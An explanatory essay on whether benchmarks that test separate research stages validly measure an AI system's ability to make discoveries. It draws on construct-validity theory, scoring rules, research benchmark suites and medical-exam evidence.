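# Do tests of separate research tasks measure the ability to make discoveries?

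## What is being measured, and what makes a measure valid

Research benchmarks for artificial intelligence (AI) are standard sets of scientific tasks, each with a fixed scoring method. Testers may ask a system to find the relevant papers on a subject, propose a hypothesis, analyze a dataset or write up a result. The system is usually a large language model (a program that learns from a lot of text how to generate more), often with tools such as a search engine and a place to run code. The testers publish its score, and readers often take it as a measure of how well the system can do research.

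The people who build the tests disagree about whether this is justified. Some test one stage of research at a time and supply whatever that stage needs from the earlier ones (a stage test). Others assign a whole project and leave the system to make the decisions between stages (a whole-cycle test). As a compromise, some assign a whole project and score the parts along the way. They all aim to measure roughly the same ability, which is to carry a research question to a sound and worthwhile finding.

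### A project about trees and street lamps

Suppose an ecologist sees a cherry tree in flower under a street lamp in March, while the cherries in a dark courtyard nearby are still bare. She wonders whether street lighting changes when city trees flower. She has other ideas she could study that spring, but she picks this one because the city is about to replace its lamps and the parks department would like to know what effect that will have.

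She reads what botanists know about trees, light and warmth, and turns the hunch into a hypothesis that could turn out false: cherries within ten metres of a lamp flower earlier than cherries further away. The city has a tree register and a map of its lamps, and volunteers have logged flowering dates for eight years. In her first analysis, the trees near lamps flower four days earlier. Then she notices that lamps cluster on built-up streets, which are warmer, and that warmth also makes cherries flower earlier. When she repeats the analysis with temperature records, the gap shrinks to one day, give or take two. She now has to decide whether that is worth reporting, and whether to shade some lamps next spring and run a proper experiment, switch to studying leaf fall, or give up. This loop is called the research cycle. It runs from choosing a problem through hypothesis, experiment, analysis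 and judgement of the result to the decision to continue, change course or stop.

A benchmark writer can turn most of it into test items. The ones below are invented, like the ecologist.

| Stage | Test item | What the item writer has already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Often none. The nearest thing: "Rank these five questions about urban trees by promise." | Which five questions are on the table |
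| Reading the literature | "Find the main papers on artificial light and flowering time." | The question, and that light (rather than city heat) is the subject to read about |
| Hypothesis | "Given these findings, propose a testable hypothesis about lamps and flowering." | Which findings matter, and that lamps are the cause to suspect |
| Experiment | "Design a comparison of lit and unlit cherry trees using 200 light meters." | The comparison, the species and the budget |
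| Analysis | "From this table of flowering dates, lamp distances and temperatures, estimate the effect of lighting in days." | The data, and the measure of success (a number close enough to the key) |
| Judging the result | "Do these results support the hypothesis?" | That support for the hypothesis is the thing to judge, rather than whether one day matters to anybody |
| Writing up | "Write an abstract for these results." | That there is a result worth writing up |
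| Continuing or stopping | Often none. The task is over when the candidate submits an answer. | The moment to stop |

Item writers have a good reason to fix the question and the data in advance, since they would otherwise have no answer key. Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell (2017) similarly argue in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* that if two people taking a test pursue different goals on the same task, it is unclear how to interpret their scores.

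The loss is clearest in the analysis row. The hard part for the ecologist was realising that she needed temperatures, but the item already includes a temperature column. No row includes the step of going back from a finished analysis to get fresh data, so a system could get full marks on every item in the table without showing that it would take that step.

### What makes a score valid

Psychologists had the same difficulty with people. When a test stands in for something they can observe directly, as a multiple-choice spelling test stands in for dictation, they can give both to the same pupils and see whether the results agree. They can't check a test of anxiety or planning skill this way, because neither can be observed directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such a quality a construct: "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected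 in test performance". One of the paper's examples is the "ability to plan experiments".

They proposed treating the claim that a test measures some construct like any other scientific hypothesis. A theory of the construct predicts what the scores should and should not correlate with, and the tester checks those predictions. For instance, scores on a test of proneness to anxiety should agree with friends' ratings of tenseness and have little to do with social class. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence and theory support interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. For a research benchmark, one would expect high-scoring systems to do well on real projects too, and the ranking of systems to stay about the same when the items are merely reworded.

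Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough bounds on how valid a test is. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate 0.40 with arithmetic scores, then at least 0.40² = 16% of their reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If they also correlate 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation, which is more informative than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid". The same calculation for a research benchmark would require an independent measure of research success to compare with the scores.

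A single test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Forty years later, Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) built a general theory on the same idea, in which validity belongs to the meaning people give to a score and the decisions they base on it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI with the example of a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Inferring that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert needs much more evidence than inferring that it can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. In the tree example, a good score on the analysis item is decent evidence that a system can estimate an effect from a clean table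 with the right columns, but far weaker evidence that it could have done the ecologist's project.

Messick describes two ways for an interpretation to go wrong. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is named after. A "research benchmark" made up of the items above would have this problem because it leaves out choosing the question and deciding when to stop. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability, and it can raise or lower scores. An item might be irrelevantly hard because it requires a file format that a good analyst could easily get wrong. The item might also be too easy if the layout gives the answer away, as the temperature column does, or if the candidate has seen the material before. Messick's example of prior exposure is a reading test with a passage that some pupils already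 know. A language model that had the published tree study in its training data would be in the same position.

This happened to a test of research skill long before AI. Cronbach and Meehl cite an analysis of the Interpretation of Data Test, which was designed to measure how well people reason from data. The scores did depend on reasoning, but they also depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about.

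As Messick admits, people will often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a broader construct such as "mathematical power". Clear writing raises a similar problem in tests of research. If the construct is the ability to reach sound findings, a grader who rewards good prose adds noise, but a finding that nobody can follow is of little use. Testers have to say which construct they mean before anyone can decide which skills are irrelevant to it.

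### One ability, or a list of parts

Benchmark builders often have several scores to combine. Whether it makes sense to average them depends on how the construct relates to its parts.

Imagine a set of mediocre thermometers, an illustration from *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017). Their readings differ a little, but they all rise and fall because the temperature does. A construct that causes its indicators in this way is reflective. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, write the relation as

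$$y_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ is the underlying ability, $y_i$ is the score on part $i$, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly that score responds to the ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. Since the errors go up about as often as down, they tend to cancel when one adds the scores together. It also matters little which parts the tester includes, in the same way that it matters little which thermometers are in the set.

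Socio-economic status works the other way round. Income, education and occupation don't rise because status rises; status is what one gets by combining them. Such a construct is formative, and the equation runs in the opposite direction:

$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \cdots + \gamma_i x_i + \zeta$$

Each $\gamma$ is the weight of a part, and $\zeta$ stands for whatever the listed parts leave out. Dropping a part now changes what the index means. Averaging or summing the parts also loses information. Three parts, each marked from 1 to 5, have 125 possible patterns of marks, but a simple sum reduces these to totals between 3 and 15. Avila and colleagues found no consensus on how to score formative measures, though they lean towards weighted sums.

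If research ability is reflective, a handful of stage tests might be enough, and their average would be a good estimate of it. The missing rows of the table wouldn't matter much, because a system that analyses data well would probably choose questions well too. If research ability is formative, a test that leaves out problem choice measures something different from it and narrower.

The closest human parallel is probably complex problem solving, which psychologists test with simulations such as Tailorshop, where the candidate runs a shirt factory with 24 variables and has to find out how they affect one another. Kyllonen and colleagues suggest that much of the argument over this skill comes from people treating it as reflective or formative without saying which. They report a meta-analysis of 60 samples and over 13,000 participants in which intelligence correlated 0.43 with performance on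 such tasks. The correlation was 0.59 for simple systems with few variables and 0.34 for systems with many. So these tasks do draw on a general ability, but it explains less of the performance as they get more complicated.

They also describe an experiment by Goode and Beckmann that bears more directly on stage tests. When people were told how the variables were connected, their performance depended strongly on fluid ability (the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems). When they had to work without that knowledge, the relationship was weak. Supplying an input, as a stage test does, therefore changed what the score measured. This was one experiment with people in a simulation, so it is only weak evidence about language models.

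Correlations between stage scores would not settle whether the construct is formative. Avila and colleagues point out that the parts of a formative construct can also correlate. Newer models also tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything, which would produce correlations between stages even if the skills were largely unrelated. Given the definition above, the formative reading looks more natural, because a sound and worthwhile finding needs both a good analysis and a good question, and neither can replace the other.

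### Adding up the parts, or passing every one

The formative equation is still a sum, though, so a high score on one stage can make up for a low score on another. This is called compensatory scoring. Under conjunctive scoring, the candidate must succeed at every stage. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 on each of reading, hypothesis, study design and write-up in the tree project, but 20 on an analysis that ignores temperature. Its average is a respectable 76, even though its finding is wrong.

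Medical schools have to choose between these rules when they examine students, and their results show how much the choice can change the number who pass. Toale, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, put 13 trainee surgeons through eight simulated procedures. Nine passed on their overall score, but only one passed all eight stations. A milder rule, which required an overall pass and a pass on at least half the stations, also passed nine. The stations agreed well with one another, with a reliability of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample is tiny, and nobody proposed failing the twelve trainees who did not pass every station. Still, the study shows that scores on the parts can be consistent with one another, as a reflective construct would predict, even when almost nobody passes all of them.

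Conjunctive scoring, which requires a pass on every part, can make the overall decision less reliable. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass three exams separately. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75, but the combined decision's estimated agreement with the students' true standing was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the reason was that only seven students failed any exam. More generally, one unreliable part can make the whole decision unreliable under conjunctive scoring, whereas an average is less affected by one bad measurement.

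According to Messick, the rule for combining scores should match the way the parts combine in reality. For research, this probably means setting minimum standards for some stages and letting strengths offset weaknesses in the rest. With a clumsy abstract, the tree project loses some readers, and a better literature review can partly make up for a weak hypothesis, but no later stage can correct an analysis that mistakes the effect of warmth for the effect of light. How often a system that does well on single stages would get through all of them is an empirical question.

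### How AI benchmarks measure up

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark builders deal with these issues. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to cut these to 522, and 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. For each article, a reviewer recorded what the builders wanted to measure, which tasks and metrics they used, and what they concluded from the scores.

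Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So only about two in five of the 445 benchmarks had a definition that most of the field would accept. In 61.2% of cases, the builders treated what they were measuring as a composite of several abilities. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some 53.4% of the articles gave evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

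These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 after correcting for chance, which is moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Because it covers language model benchmarks of every kind, from exam questions to code generation, it is useful as evidence of the field's general habits but provides little information about research tests in particular.

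Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which guard against Messick's threats. To avoid leaving out part of the construct, benchmark builders should define it precisely, state which aspects they exclude, and sample tasks that represent the whole range. To keep other things out of the score, they should control for unrelated skills, be open about the limits of recycled datasets, and check for contamination (test material that has leaked into a model's training data). In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at producing JSON, a common data format, and so looks incapable of many tasks it might otherwise manage. The remaining advice is to use proper statistics, study the errors models make, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity.

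They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and conclude that it is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths, though scores have become somewhat inflated over time, probably because of contamination. They are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning". Their advice on definitions also recommends measuring each sub-component of an ability separately, which builders of research benchmarks could start doing straight away.

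## The case for testing each stage separately

Some researchers think that a valid test has to measure each part separately. *Holonic Science*, a workshop paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, argues that high-level research tasks, such as writing a literature review, are too complex for a benchmark to measure validly. The title refers to the writer Arthur Koestler's term "holon", which means something complete in itself that is also part of something larger, like a cell in an organ. The paper proposes dividing a task until a language model can execute each unit, building a specialised benchmark for each unit and combining the results. It predicts that this combination, which it calls a "semantic sum", will approximate performance on the original task.

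Its prototype tests attributional accuracy, meaning whether a system credits claims to the right sources. The eventual aim is to evaluate whole literature reviews. Suppose a review for the tree project says that street lighting makes buds open a week early, and cites a paper. A grader can open the paper and check whether it reports that. Two graders will nearly always agree on the answer, though they might disagree about whether the review as a whole is insightful.

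A literature review can score well on content even when most of its citations can't be verified, which is a good reason to check attribution separately. In *HiSciBench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several systems write literature reviews and used a language model to score the content. GPT-5's reviews scored 4.99 out of 5, but the team could verify only 19.3% of their citations. SurveyX, a system for writing surveys, scored lower on content, at 4.61, but the team could verify 71.4% of its citations.

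Attribution is only one unit. A review can credit every claim correctly and still leave out the one paper on city heat that would have changed the project. So the holonic approach needs a complete list of units and a way to combine them. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why nobody should take the combining for granted. Good evidence for each of two inferences doesn't justify joining them, because the second may not start from what the first concludes.

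### Three ways of dividing research

Three larger suites also score parts of research separately. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (December 2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduced SGI-Bench, which divides inquiry into deliberation, conception, action and perception, or roughly reading, having ideas, experimenting and interpreting. HiSciBench, from the same month, has five levels that run from textbook knowledge to discovery. *DISCERN*, by Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (September 2026), is narrower and tests work with life-science data at three levels.

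| Suite | Part | Items | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGI-Bench | Questions that require searching the literature | 318 | 18.5% exactly right (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| | Idea generation | 315 | 55.4 out of 100 (GPT-5) |
| | "Dry" experiments, on a computer | 271 | 36.6% pass all five checks (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| | "Wet" experiments, as plans for a laboratory | 68 | 37.9 out of 100 (Grok 3) |
| | Interpreting experimental images | 291 | 41.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
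| HiSciBench | Basic science questions | 1,200 | 69.2% (GPT-5) |
| | Transcribing and translating papers | 1,258 | 67.6 and 43.3 out of 100 (GPT-5) |
| | Questions about a single paper | 6,143 | 96.2% on the text-only version in the paper's own language (DeepSeek-V3) |
| | Literature reviews | 60 | 4.99 out of 5 for content (GPT-5) |
| | Data-driven discovery | 74 | 24.8% (GPT-5) |
| DISCERN | Checking and preparing data | 79 | 86.1 out of 100 (GPT-6 Astra) |
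| | Running and verifying analyses | 102 | 81.7 out of 100 (Claude Opus 5) |
| | Forming and defending hypotheses | 22 | 72.8 out of 100 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The rows use different units, so comparing them is risky, even within a suite. In HiSciBench's headline result, GPT-5 falls from 69% on basic questions to 25% on discovery, but scores don't fall steadily across the levels in between. DeepSeek-V3 did far better on questions about a paper it was given (96%) than on basic science from memory (65%). The absolute scores from the first two suites are dated, because newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

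SGI-Bench's total score is the average of its five parts, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, 33.8. Averaging can hide large differences between systems. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 55.0 for ideas and 17.5 for wet experiments, while GPT-4.1 scored about 36.5 on both, but their totals were 31.1 and 31.5. HiSciBench reports separate scores instead of a total, and marks 60 as the level an ideal model would reach on every task.

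DISCERN has a total, but one that penalises unevenness. Within each of eight tracks (single-cell RNA sequencing is one), Huang and colleagues take the geometric mean of the three levels,

$$\text{track score} = \sqrt[3]{L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3}$$

and then average the tracks. In the tree project, four scores of 90 and a 20 for the faulty analysis had an ordinary average of 76, and their geometric mean is 67. That is lower, but it's still a decent mark for a project with a wrong finding. Only a zero at some level would bring the whole product down to zero.

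None of the three teams compares its scores with how the same models do on whole projects, which would be the natural test of a semantic sum. The teams also claim less for their tests than readers of a leaderboard might assume. Huang and colleagues say outright that separate levels and bounded tasks do not show that a system can do research from end to end, and the Shanghai team calls its stages "probes" of inquiry.

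### Many items and a fixed answer key

The practical case for stage tests starts with numbers. If a system gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the true rate probably lies within two standard errors of the score. With 5,514 questions and a score of 75%, that is a margin of about one percentage point either way. With ten whole projects, of which the system completes five, the margin is over 30 points, before anyone allows for the expense of whole projects or for disagreement among their graders. Stage items are also cheap. GPT-6 Astra's run through DISCERN cost about 69 cents per task, or $140 for all 203, not counting the grading. Ai2's *AstaBench*, another suite of separate tasks, has over 2,400 problems.

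However, benchmarks tend to have the most items for the skills furthest from discovery, so their scores are most precise for those skills. Questions about a single paper in its own language make up 63% of HiSciBench, while discovery tasks make up less than 1%. With 74 discovery items and a score of 25%, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The formula understates this margin, since items that share a dataset aren't really independent. DISCERN has only 22 hypothesis tasks. It is easy to write thousands of questions about published papers because the answers are already in them, but nobody has thousands of discoveries to turn into items.

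Control over the inputs is probably a better argument than volume. A tester who supplies the material can change one thing and watch the effect. DISCERN gives the same instructions for sound datasets as for those with a planted fault, so the prompt doesn't reveal whether there is a problem. In one task, the system has to find the regions of a genome that carry a chemical mark called H3K27me3, which tends to cover broad stretches. By default, the software looks for narrow peaks, so it runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete but underestimates the marked area.

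This kind of control also helps with a weakness of answer keys, since a right answer doesn't prove that the system used the data. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuned models got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the images. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proposes scoring both correctness and how the answer changes when the tester removes or reverses the evidence. For the tree project, a tester could swap the flowering dates of the lit and unlit trees. A system that still reports earlier flowering under the lamps is relying on its expectations instead of the data. Swapping the data is easy in a stage test but much harder in a project where the system collects its own.

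The Shanghai team limited its tasks so that they could be graded objectively, and it is candid about what it gave up. Its literature questions have short, unique answers, whereas a scientist would write a report. In the dry experiments, the model fills in missing functions in a script someone else wrote, and in the wet ones it arranges steps from a ready-made list. In the idea tasks, the model receives the motivation, the objective and the shortcomings of earlier work, and has to design a method. The team left out open-ended hypotheses because experts would need extensive review to reach even modest agreement about them. Each restriction makes the scores more repeatable but leaves the item writer to make a decision that the system would otherwise have made.

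Half of SGI-Bench's feasibility score for ideas is based on similarity to an expert's plan, so an unusual plan that would work loses marks. The best feasibility score, 22.9, may therefore reflect some originality as well as some bad planning. The team also removed questions that more than half of six strong models could answer. This keeps the test difficult, but a total score of 33.8 therefore does not show what share of scientific work a model can do.

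### Finding the weak point

When a whole project fails, it can be hard to say why. The ecologist's first result could have been wrong because of bad dates, a bad analysis or a bad question. Separate scores narrow down the cause, and they sometimes reveal faults that don't show in a high overall score. GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score in DISCERN, 78.1, but it accepted only one of eight sound datasets as sound, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. A laboratory that uses Astra to vet its data should expect many false alarms.

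Huang and colleagues also separate noticing a problem from acting on it. In 425 evaluations, a model got full marks for recognising the problem in an analysis, but in 126 of these (30%) it got only half marks for adjusting its conclusions. SGI-Bench shows a similar gap in code. Gemini 3 Pro's code ran without errors 98.9% of the time but passed all five checks on only 36.6% of the problems. In one astronomy task, o4-mini approximated an integral with a crude running total, and the error carried through to its final estimate of a volume. A developer who sees this knows to work on the model's numerical methods, because its syntax is already fine.

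Stage scores suggest that current systems are weakest at open-ended work. The models in DISCERN got perfect marks in 60.8% of evaluations at the data level, 34.2% at the analysis level and 0.6% at the hypothesis level. This drop exaggerates the difference, because the grading criteria for hypotheses include novelty, which makes a perfect mark harder to get. Astra's average falls only from 86.1 to 72.8. Still, *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion from a survey of work up to June 2026. It divides research into eight stages and finds AI strong on structured tasks with checkable answers, but fragile on novel ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgement.

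Kong and colleagues also warn that research is not a collection of independent tasks, because an early error can grow as later stages build on it. DISCERN's hypothesis tasks start from reference analyses rather than the system's own work, so a model that gets an analysis wrong is given the reference version for the next level. This makes the error easier to locate, but makes it impossible to see how much damage it would have done.

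### Specialists and trusted methods

Hardly any scientist carries out every stage of research alone. The ecologist didn't log the flowering dates or survey the trees, and she could give the statistics to someone who can't identify the trees. She relies on methods that other people have validated, and she can use a regression properly without deriving the formula. If discoveries come from groups that divide the work, it seems unfair to require a model to complete the whole research cycle when nobody requires that of a statistician.

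The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* is a multi-year project to test systems separately in three researcher roles. In the replicator role, a system uses shared data and code, as well as new data, to check whether published results hold up. Replication is valuable, and it can be done well without coming up with an original question.

The argument is convincing when a laboratory is deciding what to delegate to AI. Kong and colleagues conclude that AI is most reliable in research when humans stay in charge, and a laboratory that works this way mostly needs to know which jobs it can hand over. A score on data preparation is direct evidence about whether to hand over that job, even if the same system can't choose a research question.

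But the argument also changes what the tests are meant to measure. Doing one job in a group that makes discoveries is different from carrying a question through to a sound and worthwhile finding. The group still needs someone to choose the question, notice when the parts don't fit together, and decide when to stop, and a set of tests for specialist jobs can easily leave out all of that.

Human specialists also tend to go beyond the task they are given. A good statistician given a table of flowering dates and lamp distances would ask where the temperatures were. DISCERN leaves more room for this than most stage tests, because a system has to find faults that nobody has mentioned. But the testers choose the dataset and the analysis, and the system can't collect new data.

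### One ability behind the scores

The gaps in stage tests would matter much less if performance at every stage depended on a single ability. Any few of the tests would then be enough to measure that ability, and a high score on analysis would be evidence that a system could also choose good questions.

Factor analysis is the usual way to look for such an ability. It starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and works out how strongly each pair of tests correlates. It then searches for a small number of unseen quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations. With a single factor and standardised scores, the predicted correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is

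$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

where $\lambda$ is again how strongly a test responds to the underlying ability. If three tests have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their correlations should be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. When the real correlations come close to products like these, one factor is enough to explain them.

Some of the HiSciBench results seem to support this argument. Seven models have average scores for both basic science questions and discovery tasks, and they rank in the same order on both, from Llama 3.1 70B (35% and 5%) to GPT-5 (69% and 25%). The basic questions alone would have been enough to identify which of the seven was best at the discovery tasks.

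The factor is hard to identify. If children aged five to twelve take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and long jump, all three scores will correlate, because older children do better at all of them. Factor analysis would find one strong factor, which would just be age. Among eight-year-olds, a teacher could learn very little about a child's vocabulary from their long jump score.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that scale plays the role in language models that age plays in people. Scale mainly means the number of adjustable values in a model, which developers usually increase along with the training data and computing power. When Kearns applied standard factor analysis to results from a public leaderboard, it produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for scale.

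In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, scale influences a set of capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with an allowance for measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared in this model, which fitted the data better than standard factor analysis on measures that favour simpler explanations. It also predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to scale. These results are compatible with using separate tests, and Kearns argues that many imperfect benchmarks together can give a better estimate of an ability than any one alone. The data came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of short language and reasoning tasks, so the study is only indirect evidence about the stages of research.

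Results from the research suites fit this explanation fairly well. HiSciBench's seven models range from small to very large, and they keep the same order. Most of DISCERN's models are recent and strong, and their order changes a lot from one branch of biology to another. Huang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings don't agree at all and 1 when they are identical. W was between 0.89 and 0.95 when models were ranked by how much text and code they used, but between 0.09 and 0.57 when they were ranked by how they judged evidence and handled hypotheses. Some of that disagreement must be noise, because some tracks contain few tasks. But if skill at judging evidence barely carries over from one kind of biological data to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to choosing a question.

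Some SGI-Bench scores don't rise together. Calculated from its published results for 24 models, the correlation is about 0.65 between dry and wet experiments, but about −0.2 between idea generation and wet experiments. GPT-5 came first for ideas and third from last for wet experiments. The difficulty filter may have distorted these figures, since GPT-5 was one of the models the team used to remove easy questions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* mentions that systems also had contradictory results on CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench, two tests with similar methods.

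Even a perfect correlation would not show that a model has the missing skills, because correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are. HiSciBench's seven models rank in the same order on both tests, yet the best still fails three quarters of the discovery tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes convergent evidence, which is that a score correlates with related measures, from content validity, which is whether a test covers the whole construct or only an easily measured part. Correlated stage scores are convergent evidence, and they can't make up for a test with no items on choosing a research question.

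A pass can also be interpreted in more than one way. A system that gets every analysis item right might be good at analysing data, or good at it only once someone else has picked the right columns. Reynolds points out that two such descriptions can fit every scored item and still predict different results on the next unfamiliar case, and adding more items of the same kind may not separate them. A tester would have to leave out the temperature column and see whether the system looks for it.

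## The case for testing the whole research cycle

Removing the temperature column from the analysis item makes it more like part of a whole project, because the system has to notice that something is missing and decide what to do about it. Some researchers think such decisions make up much of research ability. If they are right, a test that supplies the inputs to every stage doesn't measure much of that ability, however many items it has.

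Stage scores can miss differences in how systems investigate when left to work alone. Suppose two systems score the same on every item in the tree project, and both find the four-day gap when left alone with the tree register and the lamp map. One then looks for other differences between lit and dark streets and fetches the temperature records, while the other goes straight to writing an abstract.

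### The argument in steps

The argument for whole-cycle tests goes roughly like this:

1. To carry a question to a sound and worthwhile finding, a researcher has to make decisions between stages, such as whether to trust a result, go back for more data, drop a line of work or stop.
2. A stage test supplies the inputs to each stage, so the tester has already made most of those decisions.
3. How well a system performs within the stages does not predict how well it would make the decisions between them.
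4. Therefore, high stage scores don't justify the conclusion that a system can do research.
5. A whole-cycle test leaves the decisions to the system, and its score depends on how well the system makes them.
6. Therefore, anyone who wants to know whether a system can do research needs whole-cycle tests.

Research involves such decisions almost by definition. A test's design determines how many of them the system has to make, and anyone can check this by reading the test items. Some stage tests, such as DISCERN, leave more decisions to the system than others do.

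The other two premises are empirical. If one ability determines both stage scores and these decisions, the scores might predict the decisions well, and then the argument fails. A whole-cycle score might also depend on something other than the system's decisions. People or software around the system may make the important choices, or graders may be unable to tell a well-run project from a badly run one.

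The most direct way to check whether stage scores are enough is to run one system on the same projects twice, first testing each stage separately and then having the system carry its own work through every stage. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) does this with projects based on published papers, each divided into seven stages. The system starts each stage either from the paper's outputs for the earlier stages or from its own. A large drop in scores when it uses its own outputs would show that stage scores overstate what the system can do, although some of the drop could come from ordinary mistakes carried forward rather than from poor decisions.

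There is some reason to expect a gap between how well systems do on separate tasks and on whole projects. Kong and colleagues think the most important failure in systems that run whole projects is the unverified handoff, where the output of one stage looks fine and the system builds the next stage on it without checking. For example, code can run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm, or a summary of the experiment logs can turn into a claim that the logs don't support. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, defines levels of autonomy partly by who decides which lines of work to pursue, reject or continue. It finds current systems strong at search, drafting and coding, but much weaker at validation and rejection. These judgements cover many different systems, though, and don't compare one system's performance on separate tasks and whole projects.

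Whole-cycle tests also lack the separate scores that help diagnose where research went wrong. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that the final result alone doesn't show which choices were appropriate.

### Checklists and whole performances

Educators had this argument long before AI. A school can test writing with grammar questions, which are quick to mark, or with an essay. The National Academies' *Knowing What Students Know* (2001) describes how the methods behind standardised tests suited behaviourism, the school of psychology that dominated research on learning in the mid-twentieth century. Behaviourists thought complex skills were built from simple components, so it made sense to test the components. Critics wanted pupils to perform the real task. Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, lists "decomposed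 task skills and complex task performance" as a contrast that matters for validating such tests. A realistic task isn't automatically a valid test, since essay marks, for example, can depend on handwriting.

Medical schools have data on this question. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates perform a task at each of a series of stations, such as interviewing a patient played by an actor. The examiner can tick off actions on a checklist or rate the whole performance. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) provided the best-known evidence against checklists. Experienced doctors may earn fewer ticks because they need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis.

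Later evidence is more favourable to checklists. Wood and Pugh note that the case against checklists rests mainly on that one study, which used two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three rounds of an exam for doctors in their first four years of training in internal medicine. At 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with experience. Only one station showed a rise in ratings but not in checklist scores.

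The results vary a lot with the quality of the checklist. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, which covered 144 trainees, checklist scores correlated only 0.19 with a rating of overall performance, while scores on a nine-item scale of broader competencies correlated 0.85. The low correlation is partly due to the checklist's poor reliability, since an unreliable score can't correlate strongly with anything. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* found that the two kinds of score were positively correlated, and concluded that both are useful.

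Scores on separate steps can correlate fairly well with overall ability and still miss the cases that matter most. *Assessment of Technical Competence for Central Venous Catheterization* (Ma, 2014) examined how examiners assess trainees who insert a tube into a large vein. The overall ratings reflected two separate qualities, technical ability and safety. Checklist scores rose with technical ability but were slightly lower for trainees with better safety ratings. A high checklist score did not rule out incompetence, perhaps because completing many steps can offset one serious mistake in the total.

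Some medical educators responded by assessing larger units of work. According to *Competency-Based Postgraduate Medical Education*, detailed lists of sub-competencies tend to become theoretical and detached from practice. The "entrustable professional activity", introduced in 2005, was meant to reconnect competencies with practice. It is a piece of real work that a supervisor hands over once the trainee can do it unsupervised. *Proposing a re-conceptualisation of competency framework terminology for health* finds a similar idea in the work of Paul Hager and Andrew Gonczi, who argued in 1996 for an "integrated approach" to competence.

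Whole-task assessment can miss weaknesses in separate skills. In 2026, *Perceived consequences of Entrustable Professional Activities implementation on the clinical skills development* described a family medicine programme where supervisors' decisions about trainees didn't match the trainees' OSCE results. One suggested reason is that separate skills sometimes get too little attention within a larger activity. This comes from the authors' own observations rather than a controlled comparison, but it is a plausible risk for research tests too, because a grader who likes a finished paper may not notice a weak analysis in it.

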